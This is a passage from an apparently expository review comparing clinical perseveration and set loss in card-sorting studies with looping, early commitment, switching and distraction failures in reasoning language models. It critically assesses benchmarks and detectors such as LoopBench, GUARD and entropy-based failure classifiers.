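| Haphazard responding ($\tau$) | No clear difference | Higher |

Steinke and Kopp interpret the shared change as inflexible thinking and the other two as disease-specific. If they are right, the model can detect differences that the error counts miss, as a solution to process impurity should.

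The samples are too small to establish this. In the ALS study, the Bayes factor for a difference in error rates was 1.27. A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses, so a value near 1 means the data hardly favour either. The patients had a higher average perseverative error rate, and Steinke and colleagues attribute the lack of clear evidence to the small sample. The finding of "similar error rates" is therefore inconclusive, and a larger study might have found a difference in the ordinary scores.

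The evidence about the parameters is also weaker than it looks. The Bayes factor for more haphazard responding in ALS was 17, which the researchers class as strong, but it compares an increase with a decrease and leaves out the possibility of no difference. If an increase and a decrease seemed equally likely beforehand, 17 corresponds to a 94% probability of an increase. The researchers dismissed a factor of 15 for another parameter, the rate of learning about keys from "right", because it probably came from one unusual patient.

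The studies also did not compare the two diseases directly. Each group of patients differed from its own healthy controls on something the other group did not, but the same underlying effect can easily produce a clear result in one small study and an unclear one in another. The tests also differed in length, since ALS patients sorted 120 cards, while Parkinson's patients continued through about 40 rule changes, which took a median of 212 cards. ALS also weakens the hands, so some of what the model treats as haphazard choice may have been patients pressing the wrong key.

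### Choosing a treatment

A clinician might reasonably accept an impure score if it predicted which treatment would help. To test whether it does, researchers could take patients with mostly perseverative errors and patients with mostly set-loss errors, randomly assign the patients in each group to one of two treatments, and see whether the better treatment depended on the type of error. None of the 20 studies and reviews in Nyhus and Barceló's table of clinical work does this. They relate scores to the location of damage, which doesn't show whether the type of error should affect treatment.

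The Parkinson's study comes somewhat closer, because it tested the same patients on and off their dopamine medication. The drugs did not correct either of the changes in retention. According to Steinke and Kopp, they made patients hold on to rule values even more and reduced learning from "right" feedback. Owen and colleagues had instead suggested that L-dopa protects patients from perseveration, though the two studies used different tasks. Neither study tested whether a patient's errors predicted their response to the drug. Steinke and Kopp list the clinical validity of their parameters among the questions for future research.

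### What a double dissociation can show

The contrast between Parkinson's disease and ALS resembles the clearer double dissociation in Owen's study, in which each of two patient groups had trouble with an ability that gave the other no trouble. Many neuropsychologists have concluded from such patterns that the two abilities depend on separate modules in the brain.

In 1995, David Plaut showed that this does not follow, using an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network represented each meaning as a set of features, with many more features for concrete words such as "bed" than for abstract ones. A direct pathway led from a word's letters to a rough version of its meaning, and a group of clean-up units then pulled that version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete and abstract words both used the direct pathway and the clean-up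 units.

Plaut removed connections to imitate brain damage. Damage to the direct pathway harmed abstract words more, because the clean-up units could still repair the richer meanings of concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more, because the network had come to rely on those units for them. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, even though it had no separate module for either.

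Perseveration and set loss could be related in the same way. Every sort uses both the part of a system that stores a rule's value and the part that selects a response, but damage to one might produce the opposite pattern of errors from damage to the other. A double dissociation would still be good evidence that the two errors don't reflect one fault of varying severity, and that might be enough to justify different treatments.

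Plaut also found that damage of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, depending on which connections were lost. Two patients with opposite problems may therefore differ only in which connections they happened to lose. This is a reason to be cautious about pairs of single cases, such as Luria's two women, and to test enough patients to see whether a contrast holds up.

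## Repetition and early commitment in reasoning models

Reasoning models can get stuck in at least three ways. They may repeat the same words, return to the same idea in new words, or take a wrong path early and stay on it. All three look perseverative, but they meet the clinical definition only if the model had a reason to stop. Nobody says "wrong" during a reasoning trace, so that reason usually has to come from the model's own work, such as a contradiction, a failed check, or an impossible answer like a fractional number of tickets.

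| Behaviour | What stays the same | When it meets the clinical definition |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim looping | The wording | If the repeated passage has already failed |
| Circling | The idea | If the model returns to a step it has found to be wrong |
| Early lock-in | The approach | Only once evidence against the approach has appeared |

### Verbatim loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark built to provoke loops. Its 700 problems are divided equally among seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles about the Tower of Hanoi, liars and truth-tellers, routes through a grid, and logicians deducing hidden numbers. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur.

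Loop rates depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. It does the same job as $\tau$ in Steinke and Kopp's card-sorting model. At zero the model always writes its most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. These are some of the LoopBench results, at a temperature of 0.6 for the open models and the default setting for Claude:

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
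|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat | 25% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning | 4% | 0.3% |

All types of model produced numerical loops, but statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, produced statement loops on only about 2 of the 700 problems.

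Some numerical loops may not be errors. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and the 500-token rule would count it as a loop if the model writes one digit per token. Duan and colleagues say they capped the precision at 500 digits to avoid this confusion, but this sample problem exceeds the cap.

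Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. They used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. With greedy decoding, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". One student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

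Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, but size seems to matter in some model families and not in others. At the lowest temperature they tested, total loop rates in the distilled Qwen family fell from 92% to 76% to 67% as the models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, loop rates rose slightly with size.

Two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's traces show why a loop alone doesn't establish perseveration. In one, the model had to pair letters to make two-letter words. It kept restating how a word is formed and eventually repeated a single sentence without end. The sentence was true and nothing had contradicted it, so the model was repeating itself without progress but not perseverating. The other trace, in which the model was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, does meet the clinical definition. The model made a mistake, reached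 a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times.

A monitor with access to a model's internals could easily recognise a loop. Duan and colleagues found that entropy falls almost to zero when a loop begins, and that the hidden states for a repeated token become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. They attribute the loop's persistence partly to the model attending more and more to its own recent repetitions. But these signals don't distinguish harmful repetition from harmless. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified internal features, recurring patterns of activity inside a model, that rise sharply during endless repetition. Amplifying these features increased repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. Harmless repetition involved the same features, though the researchers had expected different ones.

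### Two causes of the same loop

Pipis and colleagues used a maze to study why models loop. A path leads from the start to a hub with five spokes, one of which leads to the goal. They trained a small transformer on walks that, at each step, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

The hard part is choosing the right spoke. If the model can't tell the spokes apart, it divides the 0.7 among all five and gives each a probability of 0.14. Jumping back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. A greedy model will therefore jump back every time it reaches the hub, even though the examples it learned from usually moved forward. More generally, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the model can't distinguish $n$ harder ones, it prefers the easy action whenever

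$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. With greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a spoke at random.

In a second version, the example walks chose spokes at random and went back only after reaching a wrong end. There was no difficult choice to learn, but the model still slightly preferred some spokes, and these preferences tended to persist between visits. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, and its second choice on 60%. Greedy decoding never selects the second choice, so the model was not merely copying its earlier moves. It kept returning to the spokes it preferred and reached the goal 44% of the time.

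A higher temperature affected the two problems differently. In the second version, it raised accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were about as long as those of a perfect learner. In a variant of the first version whose examples included some wrong turns, a temperature of 1 shortened the loops, but the model still hadn't learned which way to go and took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

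This is a clear case of process impurity, since the same symptom has two causes and one treatment works much better for one cause than for the other. The first cause resembles the card sorter who could stop sorting by colour but returns to it for lack of a better option. The second is more like a lasting preference for one rule.

The evidence comes from a small artificial task. After a reader found an error in how the researchers had handled padding, the filler that makes training examples equal in length, they retrained the affected models. Their main conclusions did not change. They say traces from real models are consistent with both mechanisms, but that several causes may act at once and are hard to separate.

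They also found that real models became more confident in the next repetition as a loop continued. In the maze, one looping example per thousand in the training data was enough to make the probability of jumping back approach 1 during a loop. This looks more like a strengthening habit than anything Manoussaki found in card sorters.

### Circling in new words

A model often starts looping before it repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of each looping trace into 200 clusters by their hidden states. In the traces they show, the model was already moving through the same few clusters while its wording still varied.

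Some of these sentences report failure, such as Qwen3-8B's "But this is not correct, as it leads to contradictions. I'm stuck." If the model then tried the same assignment again, it was perseverating. But other clusters contain phrases such as "let me re-read the problem statement", which a model might write before trying something new. Returning to a cluster therefore doesn't prove that the model has returned to a rejected idea.

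LoopBench makes the distinction harder because some of its problems have no solution. One sample problem is to find a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and except at the start and the goal, the coordinates may never add up to a multiple of 3. The sum has to go from 0 to 36, so it must pass through 3, which is forbidden.

The sample puzzle about logicians is also impossible. Every row adds up to 50 and each logician can see the rest of their row, so each could work out their own number immediately. But in the puzzle, they say for 35 rounds that they don't know their numbers.

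The card test always has a correct rule to find. On an impossible problem, the right response is to say that no solution exists, but the question asks for one. Another sentence from Qwen3-8B describes this conflict: "This suggests that there is no solution, but the problem says there is one." A model that keeps searching may be following the question rather than failing to shift. Separate loop rates for solvable and impossible problems would make LoopBench's results easier to interpret.

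*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) describes a loop closer to the clinical concept. Its theory treats reasoning as a series of attempts, each of which may restart from an earlier step. A model can cycle indefinitely if it keeps restarting from steps it has already identified as wrong.

The theory also explains why checking may not help. Suppose an attempt has $n$ steps and the model attributes failures only to steps in the second half until it has ruled them all out. Under the theory's assumptions, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for at least $2^{n/2}$ attempts. The equal-split trace shows the same problem on a small scale, because the model rechecks the division but not the equation.

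Duan and colleagues tried to detect statement loops before the wording repeats. After each sentence $i$, a classifier computes a score $x_i$ from the model's hidden states, with higher scores indicating a loop. The detector keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal traces. The total grows when scores stay above that average and shrinks when they fall below it, so one odd sentence has little effect. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

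Across eight models, the detector gave early warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 24%, it caught 74% of loops. If 5% of traces looped, about one alarm in seven would then be genuine. The researchers also tried breaking loops by inserting an instruction to conclude, but measured whether the model finished its reasoning, not whether its answer was right.

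*Speculative Probing* (2026) used a broader label. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled each trace by whether it looped without making progress, and classifiers using hidden states matched these labels 87% to 92% of the time on a test set where guessing would give 50%. A model can fail to make progress without ignoring contrary evidence, so these detectors may also respond to loops that aren't perseverative.

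Circling accounts for only some failures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined 2,847 failed traces from 12 models and found that 11% revisited states the model had already explored. The most common failure was losing track of where things were. The sample gave equal weight to problems of different depths, so 11% is not the rate in ordinary use.

### Early errors that stay coherent

A model can also fail without repeating anything. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied traces that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote on problems from AIME and another mathematics contest. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label each segment as valid or invalid, with people checking the labels. They defined a failure onset as the point where an invalid segment followed a valid one.

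Over 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of traces had only one invalid segment. After the error, the model usually continued with steps that made sense given the mistake. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the error.

That extra length makes errors look earlier. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a trace of 40 segments, but if the model continues to segment 100, the same error falls in the first fifth. The finding would be more convincing if the paper also reported the number of tokens or segments before each error.

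Staying on a wrong path is perseveration only if it continues after evidence against that path appears. Someone who misreads a map and carefully follows the wrong road is mistaken, but not perseverating, until the landmarks stop matching. Zhu and colleagues recorded where errors began but not whether the model later met such evidence, so their data can't be used to determine how many of these failures were perseverative.

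They also restarted failed traces from the last valid segment and sampled several continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so those errors were avoidable. But restarting removed the error from the text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could have abandoned the wrong path after starting down it.

Zhu and colleagues call the long continuation after an error an "epistemic spiral", but two of their three detailed examples are closer to scattered failure. In one, the model had the right equations for a geometry problem but questioned them because the numbers were large, and switched between methods until it ran out of space. In the other, the model correctly calculated a wavelength of 4.49 centimetres, concluded that this was too long for light from an atom, and searched for a mistake. Doubting a surprising result is reasonable,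 but in both examples the model moved away from correct work.

When entropy is unusually high at the start of a new paragraph, their remedy, GUARD, tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. In the last fifth of the token budget, it also ends the reasoning if the model is about to write "Wait". On a 7-billion-parameter model, GUARD raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%, but only to 53.0% without the late cut-off. Most of the gain depended on that cut-off, so the result only weakly supports the idea that redirecting early errors matters most.

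### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of failure that a monitor might distinguish without judging individual steps. In a committed failure, the model commits to a wrong path early, so the early part of the trace should predict failure best. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, so the whole trace should predict failure better than any part of it.

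They compute five signals from the next-token probabilities:

| Signal | What it measures at each token |
|---|---|
| Entropy | How spread out the probabilities are |
| Margin | The gap between the two highest probabilities |
| Negative log-likelihood | How unsure the model is of its top choice |
| Nucleus size | How many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability |
| Near-ties | The share of leading tokens almost as probable as the top one |

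A simple classifier predicts whether the answer will be wrong using ten numbers per trace, the average and maximum of each signal. Thoria and colleagues trained and tested it on the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and on the full trace. They removed the text after the final answer because failing models tend to write more, and the classifier could otherwise predict failure from length alone.

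They scored each classifier by PR-AUC, the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really failed, and recall is the share of failures that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate. The key quantity is the difference between an early window of $T$ tokens and the full trace:

$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(T) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full})$$

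Thoria and colleagues call the end of the best early window the commitment point if that window has a higher PR-AUC than the full trace. For Gemma4-31B on a set of coding problems, PR-AUC peaked at 0.430 after 256 tokens and fell to 0.374 for the full trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the full trace scored 0.821, higher than every early window.

Of the 23 configurations classified, 14 showed committed failure and 9 persistent uncertainty. Most configurations pair one model with one set of problems, but four are difficulty levels from a single pair. The difference had the predicted sign in all 14 committed configurations and in 6 of the 9 persistent ones, or 20 of 23 overall. Across the committed configurations, the pooled difference was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.005 to +0.020.

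### How strong the evidence for two modes is

The result of 14 out of 14 is much less impressive than it looks, because a configuration counts as committed only if an early window beats the full trace, which makes the difference positive by definition. Thoria and colleagues report a probability of 0.00006 that all 14 differences would be positive by chance. That calculation would be valid if they had used something other than the difference to decide which configurations were committed.

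Choosing the best of several windows makes the problem worse. A configuration is "weakly" committed if the probability that the difference is positive is above 80%. If early windows were no better than the full trace, each would still pass this test about 20% of the time. With four independent windows, at least one would pass in 59% of configurations. The actual windows overlap, so the true figure is lower, but some of the 14 could easily have passed by luck.

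At least one case counted as committed doesn't seem to meet the rule. Qwen3.5-2B's largest difference on a set of grade-school problems is +0.005, with an interval from −0.036 to +0.045. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability of a positive difference is only about 59%.

The nine persistent configurations are a fairer test, but a weak one. Six matched the prediction, but six or more would match about 25% of the time if each had an even chance. The researchers describe the three exceptions as too close to zero to count as violations, but near-zero differences don't support the prediction either. Some apparent successes are also doubtful. For Qwen3.5-9B on graduate-level science questions, the 400-token window scored 0.029 higher than the full trace, although the definition of persistent uncertainty requires every early window to score lower. The overall result of 20 out of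 23 consists of these six successes and the 14 that the definition guaranteed.

The pooled difference of +0.013 probably overstates the advantage of early windows, because it comes only from configurations selected for having positive differences. Thoria and colleagues got +0.012 when they treated the four difficulty levels as one configuration, and +0.013 again when they added two configurations they had excluded. They also found no systematic difference in trace length between the two groups. The result therefore doesn't depend on those choices, but all of these checks keep the same selection rule. A better check would use half the questions to classify each configuration and choose its window, then measure the difference on the other half.

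Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that a model had committed to an answer or approach. The classifier can use either high or low uncertainty as a sign of failure, so we can't tell from its score which one the failing traces had. High uncertainty in the first few hundred tokens might just mean that the question is hard. Adding later tokens could also dilute a useful early signal, because half of the classifier's inputs are averages.

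Thoria and colleagues tested one practical consequence of the theory. If a model commits to a wrong path, it should give the same wrong answer each time, so agreement between repeated attempts should be a poor guide to whether it is right. They sampled 15 answers per question from one committed and two persistent configurations. In all three, agreement predicted failure much better (PR-AUC of about 0.78) than the token signals did (about 0.42). Adding the token signals to agreement helped least in the committed configuration, where the theory suggests they should be most useful. The gains were small and uncertain, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it gives little support to the idea that committed failures need a different detector.

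The labels also apply to whole configurations, not to individual traces. Qwen3.5-2B is labeled committed on three sets of problems and persistent on a fourth, but each set may contain failures of both kinds. A monitor therefore can't use the label for a model and type of problem to determine whether a particular trace has locked on to a wrong path.

Neither category matches the clinical terms. A committed model isn't necessarily perseverating, because it may never have encountered evidence against its approach. Persistent uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean scattered reasoning either, since a model may stick to one sound method while remaining uncertain about every step.

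## Switching, drift and distraction in reasoning models

In the seating trace, the model drops a working method and takes up an irrelevant detail at the same moment, but either can happen alone. A model can switch from one sound method to another without any distraction, or spend a paragraph on the seating and then return to its subtraction.

Two other failures can look similar. Over a long task, a model may drift from the task it was given to a different one. Or it may stay on task and use the right method, but lose track of a number it calculated earlier.

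| Failure | What goes wrong | Closest clinical match |
|---|---|---|
| Premature switching | The model drops a sound approach before finishing it | Set loss, if nothing counted against the approach |
| Drift | The model gradually stops following the task's rule | Set loss |
| Capture | Irrelevant material enters the reasoning | Distractibility |
| Lost values | The method is right but a number or position is wrong | Neither, since this is a memory error |

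Switching in reasoning models only loosely resembles set loss, because there is no examiner saying "right" and researchers have to judge for themselves whether the abandoned work was any good.

### Premature switching

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call premature switching "underthinking". They studied early open reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics and science problems. They used another model to split each trace into "thoughts" wherever a word such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. On the 2024 AIME problems, wrong responses were on average over three times as long as correct ones and switched about five times as often.

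Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the abandoned thoughts would have worked. They gave two judge models the problem, the thought and the correct answer. A thought counted as correct if either model reported full confidence that it could lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

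The judges' mistakes may account for much of that figure. In a trial on 55 thoughts known to be wrong, they accepted 18% as correct. If their mistakes were independent, a response made up of ten wrong thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that they accepted.

The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response came after its first correct thought:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{L_i - F_i}{L_i}$$

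Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $F_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. In one example, the first thought was sound and ended after 411 tokens, but the response ran to 7,681 tokens, for a score of 0.946. A response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model never had a good approach to abandon. The score sensibly separates giving up too early from not knowing what to do. But it doesn't reflect the reason for a switch, and one bad switch followed by long wandering scores worse than several followed by a quick answer.

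Wang and colleagues' remedy makes switching words less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. It subtracts 3 from the model's raw score for those words, which cuts their odds about twentyfold.

| Model | Problems | Change in switching words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | −14% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | −45% | 61.4% | 64.1% |
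| QwQ-32B-Preview | Graduate-level science | −65% | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | −59% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hardest MATH500 problems | −55% | 83.1% | 83.7% |

Accuracy rose every time with the penalty on switching words, but the largest gain came with the smallest cut in switching. Where the penalty removed more than half of the switching words, it corrected only about 4% of the wrong answers, so most of those switches probably did not cause the errors. The smaller gains could also be noise, since extending the penalty from 600 to 700 tokens on the tuning problems lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 37.1% for no obvious reason.

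The penalty also applies to good and bad switches alike. It would have discouraged the model in the equal-split trace from switching, which was the only thing that could have helped. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found hasty switching more often on harder problems and in wrong answers, but points out that switching can also get a model out of unproductive work. *SteadyThought* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for suppressing switches indiscriminately. It instead trains the model at the points where it might switch, so that the model learns to stay with promising approaches and can still leave the others.

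### Instability in the token probabilities

A switch might also show up in the next-token probabilities. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, define the instability at step $t$ as

$$I_t = D_t + \lambda H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy and $D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token. $D_t$ is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no likely token in common. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and scored each trace by its highest value of $I_t$.

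On grade-school arithmetic problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trace scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models often recovered from an early peak in the score and answered correctly, whereas a late peak of similar height more often preceded a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues call the first pattern corrective and the second destructive.

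$D_t$ probably does not detect changes of approach. Suppose a model writing "40 × 5" assigns almost all probability to "×" and then almost all to "5". The two distributions barely overlap, so $D_t$ is close to its maximum even though nothing has gone wrong. If ordinary text often produces values like this, the peak of $I_t$ mostly reflects entropy, which is itself an ambiguous signal.

The experiments also used small chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and stopped them after 128 tokens. The scoring took the last number in the output as the answer, so a model that needed more tokens to finish could count as having failed. Late instability in such a short answer is very different from a change of method after ten thousand tokens.

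### Distraction and longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested capture more directly in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant probability statements or Python code, and asked how many fruits there were; the correct answer was always 2.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they didn't specify a length, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both versions. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier with the mathematical distractors, though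 its reasoning traces were also shorter.

The controlled version is better evidence that longer reasoning causes the errors. In the natural version, a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. R1's longest responses may therefore have been long because it had already gone wrong.

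*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural method on other benchmarks, testing each with and without distractors. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two. With distractors, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark for every model. These results support an interaction between distractors and response length, but they don't establish the direction of causation.

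### A double dissociation between models?

Gema and colleagues report that Claude models became distracted, whereas OpenAI's o-series models resisted distractors but "overfit to problem framings". The o-series models applied the usual solution to familiar-looking problems even when the question was different. These two failures may resemble those of a distractible patient and a patient who can't give up a habit.

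The test of framing used questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the $n$ people in a room share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. o3 became more accurate when the researchers added distractors, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

A double dissociation would require Claude to do well on these questions, and it did not:

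| Model | Simple counting with mathematical distractors | Questions that resemble famous puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse with longer reasoning | Worse with longer reasoning |
| DeepSeek R1 | Worse only in its naturally longer responses | Worse with longer reasoning |
| o3 | Stable, with a weak decline in naturally longer responses | Better when distractors hide the puzzle |

Claude Opus 4 and R1 also wrote that a question resembled the birthday paradox and then tried to solve the paradox. Claude therefore had both problems and o3 had mainly one, which is at most a single dissociation. Misreading a question because its framing is familiar is perseverative only if the model keeps that reading after seeing evidence against it.

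All of these models now have successors. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, gave newer models several unrelated AIME problems in a single query and scored only the last answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and all five open-weight models did worse on the last problem than when given it alone, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. Claude again did worse than OpenAI's model, but the experiment didn't test how these models respond to familiar framings, which is the other half of the contrast.

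Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to earlier reasoning that pollutes the model's attention. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because a model might also reason less about the fourth problem to keep the whole response to a reasonable length.

### Drift from the task

In another of Gema and colleagues' tests, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions followed study hours fairly closely. With longer reasoning, it relied more on sleep and stress. This is close to set loss, because the model moved from a good rule to a worse one without any evidence against the first. Showing the model graded examples largely prevented the change.

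The Stroop task tests something similar with an explicit rule. People see the names of colours printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink, so for the word RED printed in blue the right answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic that the word interferes. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the task to language models in a *PNAS Nexus* study, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* gives these results for lists in which every word and ink differed:

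| Model | 5 words | 10 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 57% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Performed well | Stable | 24% |

When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, so the weakness was not limited to the older models.

The models could read long lists of words almost perfectly, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. They also named the ink colour well when it matched the word, but this is a weaker control because reading the word gives the same answer. Long lists of coloured patches with no words would test whether the models could identify forty colours in order.

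The Stroop failure may combine set loss and capture. The model would be abandoning a rule that is still in force (set loss) because the printed word triggers a stronger response (capture). Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention has a fundamental limit, but their experiment measured only the model's answers. A fault in how the model represents colours or uses its instructions could produce the same answers.

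### Losing track of values

*The Deterministic Horizon* examines how models lose track of positions over many steps. In its central task, a model must rearrange items into a target order using a series of fixed moves. An ordinary program can solve these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed 10 moves but only 34% of those that needed 30. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 moves.

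The paper's explanation is that each step carries a risk of error and that the risk grows with depth $d$:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o's risk of error starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. A constant 2% risk would leave about 55% of 30-step solutions free of errors, and the rising risk lowers this to 34%. The researchers estimated these values from the same accuracy figures, so the close fit doesn't test the explanation. The calculation does show that a model with a small risk of error at each step can fail on most 30-step problems, even if it never chooses a bad method or follows anything irrelevant.

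Models that could hand parts of the work to a program solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. This is consistent with a memory problem, because the program stores the positions exactly, but a program can also help search for a solution. Training on traces of the ideal length improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a habit of writing too much was probably not the main cause of the failures.

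The paper links the growing risk to attention that spreads out more as a trace gets longer. It estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in risk. It attributes the rest to weakening attention to important earlier tokens, which was not measured separately.

Memory errors can look like premature switching. If a model miscopies a number and then gets an impossible result, changing method is reasonable, but anyone who looks only at the switch will think the model abandoned a sound approach. The paper's "step to first error", the first step at which the model's stated position differs from the true one, would help to tell them apart. If that step comes before the switch, a memory error is a plausible cause. The measure works only for tasks where a program can compute the true position at every step, which rules out most ordinary reasoning.

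### Card sorting with language models

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 102 cards, described in text, to six open models from the Gemma2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. None of them reasoned before answering. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule, which looks like heavy perseveration, but guessing alone would give about a third. Gemma2-9B followed the current rule in 27% of its answers, the previous rule in 36% and neither in 36%, which is close to guessing.

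The models also did not improve with more feedback on a rule, and a model that never learns a rule has no set to shift from or lose.

The same study included a flanker task, which is closer to a test of capture. The models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response and about 40% to 60% when they called for the other one. People score above 90% in both cases. The researchers caution that the models may simply have had trouble identifying the middle letter.

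Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, showed how much written reasoning helps. They gave the 64-card version to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten times in each condition. These are the average scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the cards described in text, next to those of 30 healthy people:

| | Categories completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
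|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, answer only | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude, with written reasoning | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| People | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

About five of Claude's 6.3 perseverative errors with written reasoning were unavoidable, because they followed a silent rule change. A low count can also be misleading. With pictures of the cards and no written reasoning, Claude made only 3.1 perseverative errors, but it completed almost no categories and so had hardly any rules to perseverate on.

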